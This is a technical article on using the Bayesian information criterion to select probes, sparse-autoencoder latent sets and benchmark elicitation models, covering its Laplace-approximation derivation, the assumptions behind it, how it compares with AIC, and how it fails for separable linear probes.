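# Choosing probes, feature sets and elicitation models with the Bayesian information criterion, and where its large-sample approximation fails

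## Probes, feature sets and elicitation models, and the problem of choosing among them

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a rule for choosing between statistical models of the same data. Gideon Schwarz published it in 1978, and scientists in many fields use it, partly because it takes one line to compute. BIC gives each model a score and selects the model with the lowest. A closer fit to the data lowers the score, and each adjustable parameter adds a penalty that grows slowly with the amount of data.

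Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, relies on many small statistical models, and so does the measurement of what AI systems can do. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model's internal state differs between true and false sentences will fit a classifier to that state, and then has to decide which of several classifiers to trust. In what follows, the *network* is the AI system under study, and a *candidate* is one of the statistical models being considered to describe data about it.

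### Activations, probes and latents

A language network splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. They call the values inside the network on a given input its activations. The hidden state at a layer is the value of the residual stream at that point, so it includes the output of both blocks. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) gives this as the reason hidden states worked better than MLP outputs and attention weights as classifier inputs in almost every network it compared.

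A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a labelled property from activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple case: researchers run a set of true and false statements through a network, record the activations at intermediate layers, and train a linear classifier to predict which statements are true. The usual classifier is logistic regression,

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

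where x is the activation vector, y is the label (1 for true), w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. If x has d entries, the probe has d + 1 parameters. A neural probe puts a hidden layer between activations and label, which makes it far larger. With 4,000 activations and 100 hidden units, its first weight matrix alone holds 400,000 numbers, against 4,001 for the whole linear probe.

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. Researchers train an SAE to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *A is for Absorption* (2024), an encoder computes f = g(W_enc a + b_enc) from the activation vector a, where g is a simple non-linear function, and a decoder rebuilds a from f. The vector f is much longer than a, and training keeps nearly all of its entries, called latents, at zero on any one input. *Are Sparse Autoencoders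 Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent from a dictionary of about 131,000 entries that is active on the English phrase "living room" but stays at zero on the French translation.

A sparse probe is a logistic regression on a handful of such latents. The literature uses k for the number of latents, which can be confusing because k in BIC is the number of parameters. A probe on k latents has k + 1 parameters.

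### Elicitation models

An elicitation model describes a network's performance, not its internals. Suppose an evaluator gives a network 30 problems and collects five attempts at each, because its answers vary from run to run. The data are counts of successes, such as two out of five. The simplest candidate model has one parameter, the chance of success, which is the same for every problem. The beta-binomial model gives each problem its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters.

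The two candidates can give the same average accuracy but differ on other measures, such as Pass@5, the probability of at least one success in five attempts. Suppose the average is one half. If the network has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem, Pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, because the network nearly always fails on some problems. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, go further and mix several Beta distributions so that problems can fall into clusters, which means they must also choose the number of distributions.

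When many networks answer the same questions, evaluators can use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 networks. The probability that network m gives the rewarded answer to question j is σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)), where θ_m is the network's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply this probability changes with ability near b_j. Statisticians call θ_m a latent ability because nobody observes it directly; it is unrelated to the latents of an SAE. More complex versions give each network two or more abilities.

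A researcher probing a 32-layer network has to choose which layer to probe and whether to use a linear or neural probe. A sparse probe also requires setting the dictionary's size and then choosing a shortlist of features from it. An elicitation model requires choosing the number of Beta components or abilities.

### Why training fit cannot decide

The likelihood of a candidate is the probability it gives to the observed data, taken as a function of its parameters. If a probe gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct labels of three independent statements, the likelihood is their product, 0.288. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that product, −1.24 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Fitting by maximum likelihood means searching for the parameter values that maximize the log-likelihood.

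It seems natural to fit every candidate this way and keep the one with the highest result. Take a probe on ten latents, though, and add an eleventh. The small probe is the large one with the last weight fixed at zero; such a pair is nested. Whatever fit the small probe reaches, the large one can match by leaving that weight at zero, so

max log-likelihood (11 latents) ≥ max log-likelihood (10 latents),

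whatever the eleventh latent happens to be. In practice the inequality is nearly always strict, because even pure noise correlates a little with the labels in a finite sample. With plenty of data, a weight on a noise variable raises the maximised log-likelihood by about half a nat on average. A hundred of them add about 50 nats, and on a fresh dataset of the same size they cost about 50. This is overfitting: the extra parameters have described accidents of the training sample. Ranking nested candidates by training fit therefore always ends with the largest one.

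One response is to restrain the fit. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, so that the fitting procedure minimises

−log-likelihood + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This is the L2 form; an L1 penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, sets many of them exactly to zero. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses the L2 form with weighted examples and tries five values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The item response fits of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how much the penalty can matter. If a question divides the networks perfectly into those that pass and those that fail, the likelihood keeps improving as the discrimination a_j grows, so the estimate grows without bound. The researchers split their networks into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating questions in one half and checked them in the other. On the AdvBench benchmark, those questions kept 28% of their fitted discrimination without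 regularisation and 68% with it.

Regularisation does not solve the problem of choosing a model, because someone still has to choose the penalty strength λ. It also makes the number of free parameters unclear, because a weight that the penalty holds near zero is barely free to vary.

The more direct remedy is to score candidates on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting. Cross-validation does this while using all the data for both fitting and scoring. In the five-fold version, researchers cut the data into five parts, fit on four, score on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served once as the test. This works only if the test part is kept separate from everything done in fitting. *ESSI* (2026), which looks for SAE features matching visual concepts, splits its data by image, so that patches of one picture never appear in both the fitting and test data. *Massive Activations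 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the choice of latents inside every fold, because latents chosen using the test part would carry information about it. The best of many held-out scores is partly due to luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues choose a probing method on validation data and report its performance on a separate test set.

The score is often the AUC (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on ranking, a probe that gives every true statement 0.51 and every false one 0.49 scores as well as a probe that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, even though the second has a much higher log-likelihood. BIC is computed from the log-likelihood, so it can disagree with AUC even before its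 penalty for model size is applied.

### What a choice is for

A company that wants to detect false statements needs the probe that predicts best on new inputs, and the probe's internal form matters little. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) consider this kind of prediction a legitimate research goal and would not limit the complexity of probes used for it.

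The same freedom is a problem when the goal is a claim about what the network represents, because a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that an expressive probe can memorise randomly assigned labels, so high accuracy alone may reveal more about the probe than about the activations. Many researchers therefore accept a lower score. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes could raise overall accuracy, but uses linear ones for its main experiments. The usual defence of linear probes is that a linear readout approximates what the next layer can easily extract, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most of the transformations between layers are non-linear.

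Even a well-chosen probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 945 combinations of network, task and signal feature, using networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Linear probes could read out the feature in 847 of them. When the researchers erased the feature from the activations, 648 combinations met their criteria for causal use. That left 199 where the information was present without evidence that the network relied on it. Neither BIC nor any other rule for selecting probes can provide that evidence, because it comes from intervening on the network.

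Another aim is to keep the description short. Someone explaining a concept in terms of SAE latents would prefer five latents to sixty if the loss in accuracy were small. *ESSI* uses the smallest number of latents, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the held-out accuracy of a probe on all of them. The researchers chose the 95% threshold, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for a shorter list. *Pareto Probing* (2020) plots accuracy against complexity without fixing a trade-off between them. BIC fixes the trade-off using probability theory, with the aim of identifying the process that generated the data. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that if this process is among the candidates, the probability that BIC picks it approaches one as data accumulate, but it is doubtful that any probe is the process that generated the labels.

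### How researchers choose now

Researchers mostly choose among probes by held-out accuracy or AUC. To choose a layer, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trains a logistic regression at every layer and reports accuracy under five-fold cross-validation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest of 32 layers with the highest cross-validated AUROC. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses cross-validated AUC to choose the layer, regularisation strength and token-pooling method together. The best layer's margin over the others can be small. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the confidence interval at the best layer overlaps those of most of its neighbours.

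Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, observe that most existing detectors either fix a layer in advance or evaluate all of them. They test seven criteria that need less computation than evaluating every layer, including the validation loss after a single training run and several measures of the geometry of the activations, but they do not test BIC.

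Researchers choose probe types in similar ways. EleutherAI, a research group, tuned the regularisation of several kinds of probe with five-fold cross-validation and compared them by test accuracy. Methods for choosing feature sets vary more. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) adds one activation dimension at a time, choosing whichever most improves the log-likelihood of held-out data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by mutual information with the label, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and uses cross-validation only to set the regularisation strength.

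Some researchers are not satisfied with held-out scores. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, wrote that how to select a good probe was still debated, though the two rival criteria they examined largely agreed in practice. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) found clear limitations in validation accuracy, mutual information and description length. Description length, which Voita and Titov brought to probing, measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the extra length needed because the probe must be learned. It is closely related to BIC, as is the full Bayesian evidence, which BIC approximates and which Immer and colleagues use to compare probes in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021). The study notes *Bayesian Evidence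 and Minimum Description Length for Probes* explain that, with many examples, the evidence penalizes a probe by about ½ ln n nats per parameter, which is BIC's penalty.

Searches of preprint archives and the web in late 2026 found no paper that uses plain BIC to select a probe, but some papers use it for related choices. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) applies BIC to the weights of networks trained on drifting data, to decide how many distinct states those weights passed through. It chose 11 states for one dataset and 16 for another, both close to the largest number tried, and also reported a cross-validated log-likelihood. *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) uses BIC to choose among small neural networks, counting (p + 2)q + 1 weights for p inputs and q hidden units, plus one parameter for the noise. A neural probe has much the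 same structure, so nothing in the formula prevents its use on probes. In neuroscience, *Expert2Coder* (2019) used both BIC and cross-validation to decide how many regression models to combine.

In models of benchmark results, by contrast, researchers use BIC openly, though seldom as the only criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cite it to support describing each question with two parameters, but use other statistics to decide how many abilities the benchmarks measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses held-out prediction to decide how many abilities a single benchmark measures, with BIC as a check on parsimony. Tironi and colleagues use BIC alone to set the number of Beta components in their mixture, from one to four, but acknowledge that it may not be the most appropriate criterion.

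## How BIC is derived and what it assumes

BIC approximates the evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood. This is the probability a candidate gives to the data before anyone fits it. Computing it requires a prior, a probability distribution over the candidate's parameters that expresses which values were plausible in advance. If θ stands for the k parameters, L(θ) for the likelihood and π(θ) for the prior density, the evidence is

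Z = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ.

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior on the parameters θ. Maximum likelihood uses only the best-fitting value of θ, whereas this average also includes values that fit badly.

The ratio of two candidates' evidence is the Bayes factor, and Bayes' theorem shows what it does to the odds between them:

posterior odds = (Z₂ / Z₁) × prior odds.

If a researcher considers two probes equally plausible beforehand and assumes that one of them is correct, a Bayes factor of 20 makes the favored probe 95% likely to be correct.

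The evidence favours simple candidates without any added penalty. Knuth, Habeck and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, explain this with a single parameter whose prior is uniform over a range of width Δ. If the likelihood is high only within a narrower width δ, then Z equals the maximum likelihood times δ/Δ. They call this ratio the Occam factor, and it is below one because most of the values the candidate allowed predict the data poorly. Each further parameter brings another such factor, so a larger candidate has to fit better to have higher evidence.

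The evidence can be computed exactly in a small elicitation example. Suppose a network succeeds on 60 of 100 independent attempts at a task. Candidate A fixes the success rate at one half and has no free parameters, so its log evidence equals its log-likelihood, −69.31. Candidate B allows any rate between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. At its best-fitting rate of 0.6, B has a log-likelihood of −67.30, about two nats higher than A's. But the penalty for B's free parameter is slightly larger than that gain and lowers its log evidence to −69.41, so the Bayes factor is 1.1 in favour of A.

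### The Laplace approximation

For most candidates, including a logistic regression probe, the integral has no exact solution. The Laplace approximation replaces the likelihood with a Gaussian of the same height and curvature at the peak, because a Gaussian has an exact integral.

Let θ̂ be the parameter values that maximise the likelihood. Near θ̂, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

ln L(θ) ≈ ln L(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

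The first-order term is zero because the slope at a maximum is zero. H is the k × k matrix of negated second derivatives of the log-likelihood, so it measures how sharply the peak curves in each direction. When the observations are independent, the log-likelihood and H are both sums of n terms, so H = nI, where I is the average information per observation.

Taking exponentials turns the likelihood into a Gaussian bump whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With enough data the bump is so narrow that the prior hardly varies across it, and π(θ̂) can come outside the integral as a constant. What remains is the standard Gaussian integral

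∫ exp(−½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ nI (θ − θ̂)) dθ = (2π)^(k/2) |nI|^(−1/2),

where |nI| is a determinant. Multiplying a k × k matrix by n multiplies its determinant by n^k, so |nI| = n^k |I|. Taking logarithms of the whole expression gives

ln Z ≈ ln L(θ̂) + ln π(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − (k/2) ln n − ½ ln|I|.

The ln n term comes from the Occam factor. Quadrupling the data halves the uncertainty in each parameter, which halves the fraction of its prior range that still fits the data.

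The first term grows in proportion to n and the fourth grows with ln n, while the others do not grow at all. BIC keeps only the two growing terms and multiplies them by −2:

BIC = −2 ln L(θ̂) + k ln n.

In the example of 60 successes, the full Laplace formula gives −69.40 for B's log evidence, within 0.01 of the exact value. Keeping only the terms that grow with the sample size gives −69.60, which is about 0.2 nats lower, but it doesn't require specifying a prior or computing a curvature matrix.

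Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived the same two terms under narrower assumptions. He assumed independent and identically distributed observations from an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson. His candidate models were linear subspaces of one parameter space, each with a positive prior probability. He proved that the remainder stays bounded as n grows. Cavanaugh and Neath, in *Generalizing the derivation of the schwarz information criterion*, later derived the criterion under regularity conditions, without assuming a particular form for the likelihood. Neath and Cavanaugh (2012) briefly review the theory in *The Bayesian information criterion*.

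### What the dropped terms cost

For each candidate, BIC leaves out

ln π(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln|I|.

More data does not make this quantity disappear. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, concedes that the approximation therefore looks "somewhat crude", but argues that with enough data the error will not affect the conclusion, because the terms that BIC keeps continue to grow. In the success-rate example, with 6,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the omitted amount is still 0.2 nats, but the log Bayes factor in favour of B has grown to about 197 nats.

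The argument is weaker when candidates differ by many parameters, because the omitted amount grows with k. Suppose we rescale the parameters so that I is the identity matrix, and give each one an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the estimates are small compared with τ, the omitted amount is close to −k ln τ. With τ = 10, each extra parameter makes the implied Bayes factor, exp(−ΔBIC/2), too favourable to the larger candidate by a factor of 10. Ten extra parameters make it too favourable by a factor of ten billion, and this error does not shrink as n grows.

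BIC's error is defined relative to a chosen prior. In this example it is close to zero at τ = 1 and grows as the prior becomes broader. In the limit of an infinitely broad prior, the exact Bayes factor favours the simplest candidate whatever the data. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, warns that it makes very diffuse priors unsuitable for comparing models, even though people often choose them to seem neutral. It is therefore useful to know which prior would make BIC accurate.

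### The unit-information prior

The omitted terms cancel if the prior is normal, centred on θ̂, with covariance matrix I⁻¹, because its log density at θ̂ is then −(k/2) ln 2π + ½ ln|I|. This is called the unit-information prior because it contains as much information as one average observation. Raftery shows that with this prior, the error in the log evidence shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A prior centred on the best fit is odd, since nobody knows the best fit in advance. Kass and Wasserman avoided this problem for nested candidates by centring the prior for the extra parameter on the value that the smaller candidate assigns it, usually zero, and again giving it the information of one observation. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, report that BIC then approximates the log Bayes factor with an error of order 1/√n if the true value of the extra parameter is close to zero and the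 parameters shared by both candidates meet a technical condition. The approximation is worse when the true value is far from zero, but the evidence for the larger candidate is then usually strong enough to make the choice clear.

Most people would accept the unit-information prior as broad but sensible for a probe. If the latent is scaled to have a variance of one and half the labels are true, one labelled example carries about ¼ unit of information about the latent's weight, so the prior has a standard deviation of about 2. A weight of 2 means that raising the latent by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a true label by about 7.

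But SAE latents are often inactive on nearly every input. If a latent is always 0 or 1, and is 1 on only 1% of examples, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 20. A weight of 20 would multiply the odds by nearly 500 million, which few researchers would consider plausible. So for rare latents, BIC's implied prior is too broad and its penalty is probably too heavy.

We can also see the problem by asking what n should be. Kass and Raftery recommend counting the observations that contribute to the curvature of the log-likelihood, which in survival studies can mean counting deaths instead of patients. Of 1,024 examples, only about ten would tell us much about the weight of the rare latent. A penalty of ln 10 (2.3) would fit that amount of information better than ln 1,024 (6.9), but ten informative examples are too few to trust a large-sample formula with either penalty.

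### Reading a difference in BIC

−BIC/2 approximates the log evidence, so a difference in BIC approximates twice the log of a Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery suggest a scale for interpreting this difference, adapted from one Harold Jeffreys proposed in *Theory of Probability*. Raftery also gives the corresponding posterior probabilities for two candidates with equal prior probabilities.

| Difference in BIC | Bayes factor | Probability of the better candidate | Strength of evidence |
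|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 50–75% | Barely worth mentioning |
| 2 to 6 | 3 to 20 | 75–95% | Positive |
| 6 to 10 | 20 to 150 | 95–99% | Strong |
| Over 10 | Over 150 | Over 99% | Very strong |

These labels are defined for Bayes factors, so they apply to a difference in BIC only as far as the approximation holds. With the broad prior above (τ = 10), the error for a single extra parameter is 4.6 on this scale, which is enough to turn "strong" evidence into evidence barely worth mentioning.

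With more than two candidates, each gets a weight of exp(−BIC/2), and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives approximate probabilities. Three probes with BICs of 100, 102 and 110 would have probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. These probabilities assume that one of the candidates is true. Mattei notes that if every candidate is poor, a probability close to one means only that the winner is better than the others.

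### The conditions

The derivation relies on the following conditions.

- There are many observations per parameter. Otherwise the likelihood does not form a narrow Gaussian peak, as happens when a linear probe has more weights than examples.
- The likelihood has a single maximum, inside the range of allowed parameter values. At an edge of the range, the slope need not be zero and part of the Gaussian is cut off. A beta-binomial model reaches such an edge when every problem has the same chance of success.
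- The log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction at the maximum. In a mixture with redundant components, some parameters can change without affecting the fit, and |I| is then zero.
- The number of parameters stays fixed as data accumulate. A researcher who trains a larger dictionary whenever more activations are available breaks this condition.
- The prior is smooth and positive around the maximum, and weak compared with the data. Strong regularisation acts like a strong prior.
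- The observations are independent, or at least the information grows in proportion to n. Answers from closely related networks may repeat much of the same information.
- The candidates are few, and the researcher fixes them before looking at the data. Searching 100,000 latents for the best one breaks this condition, even if the winning probe is small.

According to Mattei, the requirements that researchers most often violate are the interior maximum and the non-zero curvature.

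The number of observations (n) that the Laplace approximation needs depends on the number of parameters (k). Kass and Raftery's rough feeling is that, in problems of modest size, fewer than 5 observations per parameter is worrying and more than 20 is usually enough. Later theory is stricter for models with many parameters. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, bound the error of the plain Laplace formula for the log evidence by a multiple of k²/n. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) proves that, in general, a Gaussian approximates the posterior accurately only if k² is much smaller than n.

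The two standards nearly agree for small probes but not for large ones. At 20 observations per parameter, k²/n equals k/20, which is 0.35 for a probe with 7 parameters and 200 for a linear probe with 4,001. The larger probe would meet Kass and Raftery's standard with about 80,000 examples, but its k² is 16 million. Katsevich and Katsevich also derive correction terms that keep the approximation accurate with fewer observations. These corrections still require k/n to approach zero, because otherwise the likelihood is not concentrated near its peak and the peak's shape cannot determine the integral.

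Theoretical bounds can also be too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. For sparse regression, *Laplace Approximation in High-dimensional Bayesian Regression* (2015) bounds the approximation's relative error by a constant times √(k³ ln³ n / n), for all sparse candidates at once. With 7 parameters and 1,024 examples, the square root is about 10.6, so the bound guarantees little unless the constant is very small. In practice, the approximation is often much more accurate than the bound implies.

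Miscounting n can reverse a decision even when the other conditions hold. Raftery discusses a 144-cell table that classifies 113,556 men from 16 countries by their own occupation and their father's. A model in which all the countries share one pattern of mobility has 16 fewer parameters than a model that fits every cell exactly, and its −2 ln L is higher by 150. A standard significance test decisively rejects the shared pattern. With n = 113,556, however, the 16 extra parameters add 186 to the larger model's BIC, so the shared-pattern model has the better BIC by 36. If n were the number of cells, the extra parameters would add only 80, and the larger model would have the better BIC by 70. Raftery recommends counting individuals. For logistic regression, he counts individual responses even when the software groups them.

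### Candidates need not be nested

BIC can compare candidates that are not nested, because its derivation approximates the evidence of each candidate separately. The standard likelihood-ratio test does require nesting, which may be why some researchers believe that BIC does too. The candidates must assign probabilities to the same data, so BIC can compare two probes that read different latents but predict the same labels.

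Kass and Raftery describe a similar comparison from psychology. Twenty people each attempted 50 database queries, and the researchers wanted to know what made errors more likely. One logistic regression predicted errors from the number of conditions in the query, and the other from two measures of the query's complexity. A Bayes factor could compare the two models even though neither was a special case of the other.

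Kass and Wasserman's result about the unit-information prior covers only nested candidates. Without nesting, twice the difference in log-likelihood doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution used to compute a p-value, and the candidate with more parameters may fit worse. Choosing between layers is also difficult because two layers may predict the labels almost equally well without either probe being correct.

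### A comparison that meets the conditions

Suppose a researcher has a sparse probe on five latents and 1,024 independent labelled examples. Before looking at these data, she chose a sixth latent to test, perhaps because its description matches the concept. Adding it raises the number of parameters from 6 to 7, which leaves about 146 examples per parameter in the larger probe. There are only two candidates, and the smaller is nested in the larger. The approximation should be good if the latents are active often enough and do not duplicate one another.

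BIC prefers the larger probe if

2 × (increase in maximised log-likelihood) > ln 1,024 = 6.93.

So the sixth latent has to improve the fit by at least 3.47 nats, or about 0.003 nats per example. If it improves the fit by 5.5 nats, the difference in BIC is 11 − 6.93 = 4.07, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 8 and counts as positive evidence. If it improves the fit by only 3 nats, the smaller probe has the better BIC by 0.93.

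This rule is equivalent to a significance test. If the sixth latent is irrelevant, twice the increase in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 6.93 with a probability of about 0.0085. BIC would therefore add an irrelevant latent in less than 1% of such experiments. An improvement of 3 nats has a p-value of 0.014, so a test at the usual 5% level would include the latent that BIC leaves out. BIC's threshold becomes stricter with more data. Raftery calculates an equivalent p-value of 0.002 for 10,000 observations and 0.0007 for 100,000.

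### AIC, consistency and prediction

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, has the same form as BIC but a constant penalty:

AIC = −2 ln L(θ̂) + 2k.

BIC favours smaller candidates than AIC does once there are eight observations, because ln n then exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter. In the example, AIC would add the sixth latent if it improved the fit by more than 1 nat. *Prediction of cancer survival for cohorts of patients most recently diagnosed* gives the equivalent p-value threshold as 0.157, so AIC would add a useless latent almost one time in six.

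Hirotugu Akaike designed his criterion to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data. Fitting a parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a nat on the training data and lowers it by about half a nat on new data, so the training log-likelihood of a model with k parameters is too high by about k nats. Multiplying by 2 gives the penalty of 2k.

BIC also has a predictive interpretation, but for a different task from AIC's. Kass and Raftery point out that the log evidence equals the total log score of a candidate that predicts each observation from those before it, starting with only the prior. After i observations, uncertainty about k parameters lowers the score of the next prediction by roughly k/(2i) nats. Over n observations these reductions add up to about (k/2) ln n. BIC's penalty is twice this because BIC approximates −2 times the log evidence. BIC therefore counts the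 poor predictions that a large candidate makes while it has little data, whereas AIC considers only predictions made after the candidate has been fitted to all n observations.

Peterson, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *A Ranked Sparsity Extension to the Bayesian Information Criterion*, classify BIC as consistent, meaning that with enough data it almost certainly selects the correct candidate if that candidate is on the list. AIC is efficient, meaning that the ratio of its chosen candidate's prediction error to that of the best available candidate tends to one as the sample grows. Efficiency does not require any candidate to be correct.

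BIC is consistent because its penalty grows with n, but more slowly than n. Omitting a parameter that matters lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of ln n. Including an irrelevant parameter improves the fit by an amount that does not grow with n, so the ln n penalty eventually exceeds it. AIC's penalty is fixed, so the chance that an irrelevant parameter improves the fit enough to be included stays the same however much data there is. *Variable selection in generalized random coefficient autoregressive models* uses this argument to prove that, for versions of the criteria suited to time series, BIC is consistent and AIC is not. The proof requires a finite list of candidates.

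Consistency does not guarantee good choices at a given sample size. Suppose the sixth latent does matter and is uncorrelated with the other five, which predict the labels only weakly. If its true weight is 0.25 per standard deviation, BIC will include it in about 91% of experiments with 1,024 examples. If the weight is 0.1, BIC will include it in only about 15% of them, against 57% for AIC. At that weight, BIC needs about 3,300 examples to include the latent more than half the time.

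Leaving out the weaker latent would, on average, slightly harm prediction. On 1,024 new examples, its true contribution is a gain of about 1.3 nats, and the error in estimating its weight loses about half a nat. Someone building a detector would therefore want to include it. A researcher who wants a list of latents that really relate to the concept might prefer BIC, because it adds unrelated latents less often. *Comparative Evidence-Based Model Choice* likewise recommends AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation.

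BIC can also be the better choice for prediction when few variables matter. Peterson and colleagues simulated regression with 250 observations and used AIC, BIC or cross-validation to set the strength of an L1 penalty. BIC gave the best predictions when only a small share of the available variables had any effect, and AIC did better as that share rose. AIC performed much worse as the number of variables approached the number of observations. Cross-validation did well throughout and did not require knowing in advance how many variables mattered.

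## A linear probe with more weights than examples

A linear probe that reads a whole activation vector can easily have more weights than examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained such probes on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model whose residual stream has 3,584 entries per token. They used layer 20, where their baseline probes worked best, and up to 1,024 examples per task. Including its offset, each probe has k = 3,585 parameters, or about 3.5 per example with 1,024 examples. Kass and Raftery already worry when there are fewer than five examples per parameter.

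If half of the 1,024 statements are labelled true, the simplest alternative to the probe is a constant guess, which ignores the activations and gives every statement a probability of one half. The guess is nested in the probe, since setting all the probe's weights to zero produces it.

### A perfect fit to any labels

Write each label y_i as +1 or −1, and look for weights and an offset that satisfy

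w·x_i + b = y_i for every example i.

These are 1,024 linear equations in 3,585 unknowns. They have a solution whenever the activation vectors, each extended by a 1 for the offset, are linearly independent. Activations from 1,024 different prompts will normally meet this condition, although a duplicated prompt would violate it. The solution puts every example on the correct side of the probe's linear boundary, so the data are called separable.

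The argument doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also holds for labels assigned by coin flip. Hewitt and Liang showed that expressive probes can memorise random labels, and even a linear probe can do so when it has this many weights.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how quickly this freedom disappears as examples accumulate. For n points in general position, the number of labellings that a linear probe with k parameters can separate is

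C(n, k) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose k−1) ].

The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first n points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels exactly when some separating boundary can pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through that point removes one free parameter, so C(n, k−1) labellings stay separable with both labels, and C(n+1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k−1).

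A probe with two weights and an offset can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of the corners of a square. In the other two, opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different labels.

When n is no larger than k, the sum contains every binomial coefficient, so C(n, k) = 2ⁿ and every labelling is separable. When n = 2k, exactly half of the labellings are separable. For the Gemma probe, that halfway point is 7,170 examples. The probability that the probe can separate a random labelling falls from 98% at 7,000 examples to 0.4% at 7,400.

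### No maximum to expand around

Take any weights that separate the data and multiply them, along with the offset, by a growing number c. If m_i = y_i(w·x_i + b) is the margin of example i, which is positive for every example, the log-likelihood is

ln L = −Σ ln(1 + exp(−c m_i)),

and this rises towards zero as c grows. With the solution above, every margin is 1. The log-likelihood is about −0.05 at c = 10 and −0.000002 at c = 20. The likelihood approaches 1 without reaching it at any finite weights, so there is no θ̂ for the Laplace approximation to expand around. An optimiser will still return an answer, because it stops once the improvements become small, and a researcher may not notice the problem.

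The curvature also causes a problem. For logistic regression, H is a sum with one term per example, and each term contains the factor p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the predicted probability. These factors shrink to zero as the predictions become certain. Each term also has rank one, so the 1,024 terms leave at least 2,561 of the 3,585 directions flat, whatever the weights. Moving the weights in a flat direction changes no prediction on the training set.

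More examples eventually bring the maximum back, but labels that depend on the activations need more of them than random labels do. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated where the change occurs when the inputs are Gaussian. For balanced labels, let X and Z be independent standard normal variables, and let Y be +1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise. Here γ is the standard deviation of the true log odds across examples, so it measures how strongly the labels depend on the inputs. With d inputs, a maximum almost certainly exists in large samples if d/n is below

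h(γ) = minimum over t of E[ max(tYX − Z, 0)² ],

and almost certainly does not exist if d/n is above it.

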